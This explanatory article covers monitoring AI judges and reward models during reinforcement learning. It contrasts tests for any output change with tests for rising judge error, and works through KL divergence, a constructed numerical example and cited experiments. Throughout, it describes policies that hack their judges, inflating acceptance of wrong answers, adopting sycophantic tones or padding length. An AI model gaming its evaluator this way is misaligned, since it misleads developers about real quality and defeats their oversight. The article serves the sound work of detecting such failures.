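# Harmful and Benign Distribution Shift in Monitoring AI Judges

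## What does it mean to monitor an AI judge during training?

An AI judge is a model that scores, accepts or rejects another model's outputs in place of a human. During training, a language model writes answers, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before training, developers decide whether to trust the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a batch of answers. Because training then changes the answers, monitoring an AI judge means checking, while training is still running, whether the judge is still about as reliable as that comparison suggested.

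### The training loop

The model in training is called the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and it produces an answer by sampling from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples answers, collects a score for each, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. It then repeats the process with the adjusted policy. For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy for 100 steps. At each step, they sampled eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems and compared each answer's score with the average for all eight answers to that problem.

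Training needs no judge when an automatic check exists, such as a reference answer or a unit test, but much of what people want from a language model has no such check. One option is to fit a reward model to human comparisons between pairs of answers, then use it to score answers during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as the standard pipeline. Another option is to have a language model read and grade each answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large language models, describes an unusual version of this for tasks that are hard to verify, in which the model being trained also grades the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. Reward models and grading language models are both AI judges, since each stands in for a human verdict.

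### Human labels and judge error

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the usual way to check how reliably an AI judge can stand in for humans when answers are either right or wrong. Humans and the judge label the same set of answers, and comparing their labels shows how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. The paper treats the human labels as the truth and assumes that annotators have already settled any disagreements, which is safer to assume for arithmetic than for essay grading.

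The human-labelled set is the *calibration data*. It gives an estimate of *judge error*, the expected value of a chosen loss between the judge's verdict and the human label. With the simplest loss, which counts disagreements, judge error is the share of answers on which the judge and the human differ. The judge can disagree by rejecting a right answer, which wastes a good example, or by accepting a wrong one, which does more damage in training because the algorithm then makes such answers more common. The *false acceptance rate*, often called the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It can be high even when judge error is low, if wrong answers are rare.

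All of these numbers describe the judge on a particular population of answers. Lee and colleagues first assume that the calibration answers and the answers under evaluation have the same distribution, then later drop that assumption. Reinforcement learning violates this assumption almost immediately. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that best fits human preferences on the initial policy's answers typically remains the best fit only for the first training step. Any difference in prompts or answers between the calibration data and the current outputs is a *distribution shift*.

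The direct way to learn how well the judge is doing now is to collect *on-policy labels*, which are human labels on outputs sampled from the current policy. This takes human time, and each batch covers only a policy that the next few updates will replace.

### How far the policy has moved

The usual measure of movement is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each answer sampled from the current policy, we divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The average over many answers is the KL divergence, in *nats*. It is zero only if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the current policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gave.

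The same logarithm measures evidence that the policy has changed. If an answer is four times as probable under the current policy as under the starting one, seeing it adds log 4, or about 1.39 nats, of evidence for a change. KL divergence is therefore also the average evidence per sample available to an ideal test for change.

Many training recipes lower the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence because, according to Liu and colleagues, a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. KL divergence measures this drift in nats, but the same amount of drift can affect two judges very differently. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems against several frozen judges and recorded when each judge had been fooled to a set degree. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached that point against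 a 3-billion-parameter judge after 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer, while a 1.5-billion-parameter policy took 13.5 to 15.8 nats against a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and raises an alarm when the data would be too improbable if that hypothesis were true. A monitor of an AI judge can test either of two null hypotheses. P₀ is the distribution of the calibration data, and Pₜ is the distribution of outputs at training step t. R₀ and Rₜ are the judge error under P₀ and Pₜ. The *tolerance* ε is the rise in judge error that the developers agree in advance to accept without an alarm.

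| Test | Null hypothesis | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shift test | Pₜ = P₀ | The outputs have not changed. |
| Risk test | Rₜ ≤ R₀ + ε | Judge error has not risen by more than the tolerance. |

A distribution shift is *harmful* if it raises the judge's error by more than ε and *benign* otherwise, so even a large shift is benign if it makes the judge more accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) drew this distinction for deployed prediction models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

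The two tests need different data. A raw shift test needs only outputs, which training turns out by the thousand at no extra cost. A risk test needs human verdicts on current outputs, or something that can take their place. So the raw shift test is the tempting one, and practical advice tends to lean the same way. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, tells engineers to track score distributions, rejection rates and disagreement among verifiers during reinforcement learning. None of these requires a human label, and all of them can move while judge error stays where it was. (The survey also recommends independent tests of the trained policy, which come closer to the second hypothesis.)

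### Four combinations

Outputs may or may not have changed, and judge error may or may not have risen by more than the tolerance. The pair of tests should give a different result in each of these four cases.

| | Judge error within tolerance | Judge error above tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs unchanged** | Neither test should alarm. | Only the risk test should alarm. |
| **Outputs changed** | Only the raw shift test should alarm. | Both tests should alarm. |

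The top-left case is the start of training, when the calibration data come from the starting policy and nothing has moved yet.

Agnihotri and Kapoor provide a fairly clean example of the bottom-left case, in which the outputs change but the judge remains reliable. They adjusted a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it. The policy's accuracy on a held-out mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Yet the judge's average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. A raw shift test comparing the policy's outputs with the calibration data would have raised a correct but useless alarm before the first update, because the calibration answers came from different models.

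This is one training run, conducted by employees of the company that built the judge, and it used an answer key instead of human labels. The gap between the judge's average score and the true accuracy can also stay flat while the judge makes larger mistakes, if its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The same frozen judge did worse when the prompts changed. On problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average score of 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17.

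Wang's experiment is the bottom-right case. The calibration answers came from the starting policies themselves, so the match at the start was much better, but this did not help. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, the false acceptance rate rose from 0.27 to 0.86 within 150 steps. The judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers to held-out problems at the start and 91% at the end, while accuracy on those problems fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge, paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accepted a fluent solution that was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

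A rough estimate of judge error is possible for the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge. In the first ten steps, about 76% of that policy's training answers were wrong and the judge accepted 27% of those, so accepted wrong answers made up about a fifth of everything sampled (0.76 × 0.27). Later, even in the policy's best stretch, 61% were wrong, and with the judge accepting 86% of wrong answers, the share was above one half (0.61 × 0.86), which is more than any sensible tolerance would allow. "Wrong" again means wrong by an answer key. Wang checked 300 accepted answers that the key had marked wrong and found that 5.7% were parsing mistakes, far too few to explain the rise.

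In the top-right case, judge error changes even though the outputs do not. This can happen only if the judge or the human standard changes, and the judge may change. *Who Drifted* (2026) points to version updates and silent prompt changes in judges that developers rent as a service. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, agreement with human scores clearly rose in two of five version updates and clearly fell in two others. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that, on the same conference submissions, the judge's acceptance rate fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions of two commercial models. Those submissions have no settled human verdicts, so the result shows that the judge's verdicts changed but not whether its error rose or fell.

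### A constructed example

A small example with invented numbers makes the bottom row of the table concrete. No experiment produced these figures; they keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose that the starting policy's answers fall into five groups:

- 50% are right, and the judge accepts them.
- 10% are right, and the judge rejects them.
- 30% are wrong, and the judge rejects them.
- 9% are wrong, and the judge accepts them.
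- 1% are wrong in a particular way that earns an extra-high score.

Accuracy is 0.60. The judge disagrees with the human label on the second, fourth and fifth groups, so judge error is 0.20.

Training now shifts weight towards high scores. Liu and colleagues give an exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(score/τ), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a rejected answer scores 0, an ordinary accepted answer 1, and the rare kind 2, and let w = exp(1/τ). Before rescaling, rejected answers keep their weight, the weight of ordinary accepted answers is multiplied by w, and the weight of the rare kind is multiplied by w². A larger w means a weaker penalty or, loosely, training that has gone further.

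At w = 4, the five weights are 200, 10, 30, 36 and 16, which sum to 292. Accuracy is 210/292, or 0.72, and judge error is (10 + 36 + 16)/292, or 0.21. The other columns follow the same way.

| | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 16 | w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 50% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 40.4% |
| Right, rejected | 10% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, rejected | 30% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, accepted | 9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
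| Wrong, extra-high score | 1% | 5.5% | 20.6% | 51.8% |
| Share accepted | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| **Accuracy** | **0.60** | **0.72** | **0.65** | **0.41** |
| **Judge error** | **0.20** | **0.21** | **0.33** | **0.59** |
| False acceptance rate | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| KL divergence from start (nats) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.92 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, judge error can reach 0.25 before anyone needs to be alerted. The shift at w = 4 is then benign because judge error has changed by only about one point, although the outputs have changed a good deal and accuracy has risen by 12 points. The shift at w = 16 is harmful because judge error is 13 points above its starting value. Judge error crosses the 0.25 threshold at w ≈ 7.7.

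Whether the shift at w = 4 counts as "benign" depends on the choice of loss. Judge error barely changes there because two changes nearly cancel. The judge rejects fewer right answers, because few rejected answers are left, and it accepts more wrong ones. Tracking the false acceptance rate instead would show a rise from 0.25 to 0.63 over the same stretch.

Without on-policy labels, a developer can observe the share accepted and the KL divergence, but none of the rows that depend on correctness. The two observable rows rise steadily from left to right, whether the policy is improving or getting worse.

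## Why does a test for any change in outputs alarm constantly under reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. A raw shift test's null hypothesis is that the outputs have not changed, which is false after the first update that has any effect. A sensitive enough test will therefore alarm near the start of every run, including those that go well.

### Why this is not a false alarm

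A statistical false alarm is one raised when the null hypothesis is true, and a test at the 5% level raises one in at most 5% of such cases. Here the null hypothesis is that the distribution of outputs has not changed. Once training has changed the policy, that hypothesis is false and the alarm is a correct detection, so better statistics would not stop it. The developers wanted to know whether judge error had risen, but the test compared distributions of text.

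The same problem arises in monitoring deployed models. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a vision model that classifies pictures of animals. The reference pictures come from all hours of the day, so a batch of night-time pictures always differs from them, and a test of equality would alarm at every time step. Reinforcement learning is meant to change a model's outputs, so a test for any change would alarm constantly there too.

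Outputs change even when there is no judge to exploit. As a control, Wang trained the same two policies with an answer key as the reward. The accuracy of training answers rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.47 for the smaller policy, and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the larger one. In the first 50 steps, most of the rise came from sharpening, in which the policy's random samples concentrate on the answers it already favoured. A test for any change in outputs would alarm on these runs too.

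### How quickly an ideal test alarms

The best possible raw shift test divides each new answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, the same ratio used in the definition of KL divergence. It multiplies these ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the policy has not changed, the product has an average value of 1 however many answers are included, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, which limits the false alarm rate to 5%.

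In the constructed example at w = 4, an ordinary accepted answer has a ratio of 1.37, a rare extra-high-scoring answer 5.48, and a rejected answer 0.34. The alarm sounds when the product of the ratios reaches 20, so ten ordinary accepted answers in a row would set it off. On a logarithmic scale, the threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and each answer adds the KL divergence on average. The test therefore needs roughly ln(20)/KL answers to sound the alarm.

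Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that any test with false-alarm probability α needs at least ln(1/α)/KL samples on average. The likelihood-ratio test described above, which goes back to Abraham Wald in 1945, approaches this limit as α shrinks. At α = 5% it needs slightly more, because the total usually overshoots the threshold on the last answer.

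The table applies the formula to the constructed example and adds three values of w to show early training and the point where harm begins.

| w | Accuracy | Judge error | KL divergence (nats) | Answers until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.0012 | about 2,600 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.057 | 53 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 7.7 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 4 |

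The test raises an alarm after about 15 answers under the benign shift at w = 4 and after about 4 under the harmful shift at w = 16. The first alarm therefore comes long before the shift becomes harmful.

Suppose a training run raises w from 1 to 16 over 100 steps, multiplying it by the same factor each time, and samples 1,024 answers per step. *GOPO* (2026), which tests a training method based on ranked rewards, samples the same number, with eight answers to each of 128 prompts. The ideal test then alarms, on average, in the fourth step, when accuracy has risen by about one point. Judge error does not pass the tolerance until step 74.

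Policies in real runs move further than this. Wang's had moved at least 5 nats per answer by the time they fooled their judges to the set degree, so one average answer carried more than the 3 nats the alarm requires. The alarm would have come much earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty. Wang used no penalty, and the 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge to the set degree at around step 17. If growth was quadratic in that run too, the policy had moved roughly 0.02 nats per answer after one step. With 64 answers per step, the ideal test would have alarmed in the second step. This is a rough estimate, since Wang raised the learning rate gradually over the first three steps, but the gap between step 2 and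 step 17 leaves room for error.

A developer who can compute these ratios has the weights of both policies and hardly needs a test to learn that they differ.

### Tests that work from the text alone

Often the developer can't get the probabilities, for instance because the calibration answers came from other models. The developer then has only two sets of text and must decide whether they came from the same source. Cobb and Van Looveren describe the two main tools for this.

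A kernel test turns each answer into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. It detects a difference between old and new answers if answers within each group resemble each other more than they resemble answers in the other group. A classifier test trains a model to tell old answers from new ones, then measures its accuracy on answers held out from training. It detects a difference if the model is more accurate than luck would explain.

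Kernel and classifier tests are both slower than the ideal test because they are not given the change in advance. A kernel test can miss a change that its vectors do not capture, and a classifier test uses part of the data to train its classifier. Reinforcement learning also makes the change harder to detect because it alters little of the text. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. It measured how far the two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) diverged at each position in an answer. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. Yet swapping a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers progressively recovered the gain in performance.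 A kernel test that averages over whole answers has to detect those few changed positions among mostly unchanged text.

Training produces enough output to make up for the loss. If a classifier guesses the source of an answer correctly only 55% of the time, testing it on about 1,100 held-back answers, half old and half new, gives a 95% chance of an alarm at the 5% level. *GOPO* produces almost that many new answers in one step and about half a million over the 500 steps of training its smallest model. Eight answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than eight independent ones, but this delays the alarm by a few steps at most.

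Even a crude test can do nearly as well as the ideal one. In the constructed example at w = 4, a test that ignores the text and uses only the judge's accept-or-reject verdicts needs about 18 answers, compared with 15 for the ideal test.

### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty can delay the alarm by restraining drift, but it does not make the null hypothesis true. A penalty strong enough to prevent alarms would also stop the policy from learning much. Every column of the constructed example is already the best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ = 1/ln w. At w = 4, τ is about 0.72. Raising τ to 10.5 lowers w to 1.1 and delays the alarm from 15 answers to about 2,600, but it also cuts the gain in accuracy from 12 points to 1.

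A moderate KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but this may not be enough to protect the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that severe overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising while real quality falls, routinely occurs even under strict KL limits. For example, a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little increase in KL divergence.

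Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in a synthetic setting where a 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human and smaller reward models served as the judge. At any KL divergence, the large model gave the same score with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

Many current recipes leave the penalty out. *iGRPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of reinforcement learning for reasoning, tried several penalty strengths, found only marginal gains, and concluded that omitting the penalty simplifies the pipeline with little loss in performance. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference policy used to measure drift, so that training can continue for longer. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero without changing the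 policy's outputs, so the divergence would mislead a developer who used it to monitor how far the policy has moved from the calibration data.

### Raising the threshold

Developers could instead require stronger evidence before an alarm. Lowering the false-alarm probability from 5% to one in a million raises the required evidence from 3.0 to 13.8 nats. In the constructed example at w = 4, the ideal test then needs 69 answers instead of 15. In the 100-step run, the alarm moves from step 4 to step 7, still 67 steps before the shift becomes harmful. Stricter evidence only makes developers more certain that the outputs have changed, which they already knew.

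A more sensible test alarms only when the KL divergence exceeds a budget. *GOPO* uses such a budget to decide when to stop training. It records the KL divergence of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 500 steps and stops larger models when they reach the same value, which takes them roughly half as many steps. The paper uses the budget to compare models fairly and does not propose it as a check on the reward model.

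For the constructed example, the right budget would be 0.40 nats, because judge error reaches the tolerance there. But finding that number took human labels, and changing very few of them would make it wrong. Suppose human labellers had judged the rare 1% of answers with an extra-high score to be right instead of wrong. The policy would write the same answers and the judge would give them the same scores, so the KL divergence at every w would be unchanged. But judge error would start at 0.19 and fall to 0.14 at w = 7.7 and 0.12 at w = 16. A budget of 0.40 nats would then stop a run in which the judge was becoming more accurate. No threshold on unlabelled outputs can separate these two cases, because the unlabelled outputs are identical.

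Judging by measured runs, a universal budget is unlikely to work either. A budget of 10 nats would have been reached too late for one of Wang's two pairs of policy and judge and too early for the other. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning increases KL divergence far more than sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers amounts to only about 6 nats. They also point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either the judge's score or the true score.

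### Comparing with the previous checkpoint

Another option is to compare each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the previous one instead of with the calibration data. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so this test can avoid alarms during ordinary training and still detect a sudden change, such as a switch to a new answer format.

Comparing each policy only with the previous one misses slow drift. In the 100-step run, consecutive policies differ by at most 0.0001 nats. A new test with 1,024 answers at each step yields about 0.1 nats of evidence, a thirtieth of what the alarm requires. Almost every comparison passes, even though judge error rises from 0.20 to 0.33 over the run.

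Summing the divergences between neighbouring checkpoints understates the total change, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The hundred small divergences sum to less than 0.01 nats, although the first and last policies are 0.74 nats apart. Gao and colleagues likewise assume, when analysing repeated rounds of training, that the square root of the KL divergence adds up from round to round, not the divergence itself.

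A test that accumulates evidence across comparisons, instead of starting afresh each time, would catch the drift. But its null hypothesis would be that the policy never changes, which is false because reinforcement learning changes the policy. In the 100-step run, this test alarms about a third of the way through, at w ≈ 2.5, when judge error is still 0.20.

Common training algorithms already include a limit of this kind. Gao and colleagues note that proximal policy optimization, which they used in their experiments, implicitly penalises movement away from a recent policy rather than the initial one. This limits how fast the policy moves, but only indirectly affects how far it ends up from where it started.

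### Exempting expected changes

Cobb and Van Looveren favour letting developers declare some changes harmless. In their framework, the developer specifies a context variable, such as the time of day for the animal pictures, and the test raises an alarm only for differences that this variable cannot explain. For a language model in training, the context might be answer length, which often grows as the policy learns to reason for longer.

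This would remove a known source of useless alarms. However, developers have to choose the exemptions before they know how the policy will exploit the judge, and the policy may exploit a feature they exempted. For example, Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments they saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A test that exempted length would miss this failure. Any change, harmful or not, that the developers did not think to exempt would still set off the alarm.

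### What a constant alarm is worth

The usual measure of an alarm's worth is its *precision*, the share of alarms that point to real harm. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are harmful. Let r be the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm, and f the share of benign cases that do. Then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

An alarm that always sounds has r = f = 1, and its precision is b, so the developer learns nothing from hearing it. The same is true whenever r equals f. An alarm that sounds in only a third of cases is just as uninformative if it sounds at the same rate for benign and harmful cases.

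In the 100-step run, the raw shift test alarms at every step from step 4 onwards, 97 steps in all. Judge error is above the tolerance in only the last 27 of these, so the test's precision is 28%. A developer who stopped to collect human labels at every alarm would find nothing wrong the first 70 times.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) quantify this for whole training jobs in *EvalStop*. They study a platform that runs many fine-tuning jobs on shared processors, including some that use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In some RLHF jobs, the model hacks the reward, so its quality peaks and then declines. The goal is to stop those jobs and let the healthy ones continue.

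The proposed rule, EvalStop, stops an RLHF job after two consecutive declines in the job's score on an independent evaluation. One comparison rule stops every RLHF job at 65% of its planned length, and another stops a job when its training loss levels off. The table shows each rule's precision as the share of hacking jobs varies.

| Intended share of RLHF jobs that hack | Stop every RLHF job | Stop when loss levels off | EvalStop |
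|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 21.8% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 95.3% |
| 60% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 78.1% | 75.8% | 99.4% |

The rule that stops every RLHF job catches all the hacking jobs, and its precision is close to the base rate of hacking in each row. Small deviations are expected because a random draw decides which jobs hack. The loss rule's failure is more instructive. At the 60% setting it catches only 38% of hacking jobs, so it is far from a constant alarm, but its precision is no better than that of the rule that stops every job.

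Zhang and colleagues write that the stop-everything rule ends about 65% of healthy RLHF jobs, but by definition it ends all of them. Their percentage makes sense only if the denominator also includes the platform's other fine-tuning jobs, which the rule never stops. EvalStop's false-positive rate of 1.5% probably uses the same denominator, and by my arithmetic would be between 2% and 3% of healthy RLHF jobs.

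All of these jobs are simulated, and no language model was trained.

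## When does a change in outputs raise the judge's error?

If the judge and the human standard both stay the same throughout training, the chance that they disagree about a given answer to a given prompt is fixed. Training only changes how often the policy gives each answer, so judge error rises when the policy moves towards answers that the judge tends to get wrong, and falls when it moves away from them.

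In symbols, let x be a prompt together with an answer, and let e(x) be the chance that the judge and the human disagree about it. Judge error at step t is the average of e(x) over the current outputs, so the change since calibration is

Rₜ − R₀ = Σ (Pₜ(x) − P₀(x)) e(x),

where the sum runs over all possible prompts and answers. In the constructed example, e(x) is 1 for the three groups that the judge gets wrong and 0 for the other two. Between w = 1 and w = 4, the right answers that the judge rejects lose 6.6 percentage points of the total, the ordinary wrong answers that it accepts gain 3.3, and the rare extra-high-scoring ones gain 4.5. Judge error therefore rises by 1.2 points.

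### How much harm a shift of a given size can do

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the total share gained by all the answers that became more probable. At w = 4 it is 0.26, because the accepted answers together went from 60% to 86% of outputs. Since e(x) always lies between 0 and 1, judge error cannot change by more than this distance. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then relates the distance to KL divergence:

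|Rₜ − R₀| ≤ TV(Pₜ, P₀) ≤ √(KL/2).

If the prompts are the same as at calibration, the KL divergence here is the usual one per answer, averaged over prompts.

A developer with a tolerance of ε can therefore rule out harm without new labels if the KL divergence is below 2ε². For a tolerance of 0.05, that is 0.005 nats. In the 100-step run, the policy passes 0.005 nats in the eighth step, long before the shift becomes harmful. Real runs may lose the guarantee even sooner. By the rough estimate in the previous section, Wang's smaller policy had moved about 0.02 nats after one step, which allows the judge's error to change by up to 10 points.

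| w | KL divergence (nats) | Largest change allowed by KL (points) | Total variation distance (points) | Actual change in judge error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0012 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 17 | 15 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 32 | 26 | +1.2 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 61 | 37 | +13 |
| 64 | 1.92 | 98 | 51 | +39 |

A large shift in outputs does not show that the judge's error has risen, although a small shift rules out a harmful rise. At w = 4, for example, the bound allows the error to rise by 32 points, but the actual rise is about 1 point. Beyond 2 nats, the KL bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the error.

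The total variation bound cannot be tightened, because some judges reach it. If a judge were wrong about every answer it accepts and right about every answer it rejects, the same shift to w = 4 would raise its error from 60% to 86%, the full 26 points that the bound allows. Nobody would knowingly train against such a judge, but telling it apart from the one in the constructed example requires human labels.

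### Why optimization is not a neutral shift

Some shifts, such as a change of language, arise independently of the judge. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated English texts and their summaries into French, Spanish and German, and measured how often a reward model picked the summary that people preferred. Its accuracy was 72.3% on the original English. It fell to 70.3% when only the texts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were. With a tolerance of 5 points, translating only the texts was a benign shift, but translating the summaries was harmful.

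The translation software did not use the reward model's scores, so any overlap between the shift and the reward model's weaknesses was accidental. In reinforcement learning, the judge's own scores determine which answers become more common, so training itself produces the overlap.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this precise. Let s(x) be the judge's score and let θ = 1/τ, which is ln w in the constructed example. The policy is

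P_θ(x) = P₀(x) exp(θ s(x)) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities for each prompt to sum to one. Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to θ. The result is s(x) − S, where S is the average score under the current policy for that prompt. An answer that scores above average gains probability and one that scores below average loses it. Algorithms that compare each answer's score with the average for its prompt push the policy in the same direction.

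Judge error is the sum of P_θ(x) e(x), so its rate of change is

dR/dθ = Σ P_θ(x) (s(x) − S) e(x) = Cov(e, s).

The right-hand side is the covariance between error and score under the current policy. When the answers the judge gets wrong score higher than average, the covariance is positive and further training raises judge error; when they score lower, it is negative and error falls. The total change in judge error between two points in training is the sum of this covariance over that interval.

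Replacing e with s in the same derivation shows that the average score changes at a rate equal to the score's variance, which can't be negative. The average score therefore rises whether the judge is becoming more or less accurate, so we can infer little about the judge's accuracy from a rising reward.

With many prompts, the covariance has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged, because training moves probability between answers to the same prompt but does not choose the prompts. If a judge makes most of its mistakes on hard prompts, where scores are low, a covariance computed over all outputs would be negative, which suggests that training is safe. Training will still make the judge less accurate if the wrong answers to each hard prompt outscore the right ones.

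### Flat error followed by a climb

In the constructed example, the covariance starts slightly below zero and ends well above it. The table shows how much each of the three misjudged groups contributes to the covariance, in percentage points of judge error per unit of θ. A group's contribution is its share of the outputs multiplied by its score minus the average score.

| | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 16 | w = 64 |
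|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, rejected | −6.1 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, accepted | +3.5 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| Wrong, extra-high score | +1.4 | +5.9 | +17.0 | +25.2 |
| **Covariance** | **−1.2** | **+3.8** | **+14.1** | **+21.3** |

At first, the policy gives fewer of the right answers that the judge would reject. This lowers judge error by more than the growth in accepted wrong answers raises it, so judge error dips from 0.200 to 0.197 at w ≈ 1.6. But the policy soon runs out of rejected answers to drop, while the rare group keeps growing and raises judge error faster as it gets larger. By w = 16, ordinary accepted wrong answers have even started to become less common, because the average score has risen above theirs.

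A developer could estimate the covariance before training, since the calibration data contain both scores and human labels. Here the developer would predict from the estimate that training is about to make the judge slightly more accurate, which is true for about the first 18 of the run's 100 steps.

The calibration data could also miss the rare group. This group makes up 1% of the starting policy's answers, so a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none from it. A developer projecting from such a sample would expect judge error to fall to about 0.16 at w = 16, when the true error is 0.33.

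Making the flaw a hundred times rarer only about triples the time before judge error exceeds the tolerance, because exponential tilting multiplies the share of extra-high-scoring wrong answers at every step. If these answers started at 0.01% of outputs instead of 1%, with ordinary accepted wrong answers making up the difference, a calibration set of 500 would miss them 95% of the time. Judge error would first fall to 0.17 and then climb past the tolerance at w ≈ 670. If the run continued at the same pace, that would happen around step 235 instead of step 74.

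### The same pattern in the quality of outputs

The derivation applies to any average, including the average quality of the answers. Average quality rises while quality has a positive covariance with the judge's score, and falls once that covariance turns negative.

In the constructed example, accuracy peaks at w ≈ 5.1, around step 59 of the 100-step run. By then, judge error has been rising since about step 18 but is only 0.22. It doesn't pass the tolerance until step 74, so the policy gets worse for 15 steps while the shift still counts as benign. A tolerance on disagreement does not mark where training stops helping, and a developer who wants to detect that point needs a tighter tolerance or a different measure.

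Experiments with reward models found this rise and fall some years ago. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that, in the synthetic setting of Gao and colleagues, the reward from the model that stood in for the human first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and later declined. The covariance explains the early rise. For a small shift, the change in the average of any quantity is about θ times that quantity's covariance with the score, while KL divergence grows with θ², so the change is proportional to √KL.

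*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) writes the full curve as

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

Here R is the gain in true reward, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. By this formula, the gain falls to zero when KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak of R. The paper found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. So the pattern does not depend on an explicit judge. But estimating α and β requires measurements of true quality, which a developer without labels lacks.

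### Reward models fitted to the starting policy

The covariance argument does not explain why the judge makes mistakes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a source for some of a reward model's mistakes. It describes overoptimization as *covariate shift* under a *misspecified* model. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly.

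A shift in outputs can raise the judge's error when the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only score length along a straight line. If the starting policy's answers are between 50 and 150 words long, the best line slopes upwards and ranks them well. Training then rewards length until the policy produces 400-word answers, which the reward model scores above better answers of 200 words. Collecting a million more comparisons from the starting policy would only estimate the same slope more precisely. A reward model that could fit a curve could in principle avoid this problem, but short answers alone would provide very little information about where the curve should turn down.

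This is why the parameters that best fit human preferences on the starting policy's answers (θ°) usually stop being the best fit once training begins. The estimated direction of improvement for the policy is then generally wrong too, even with unlimited labels and training.

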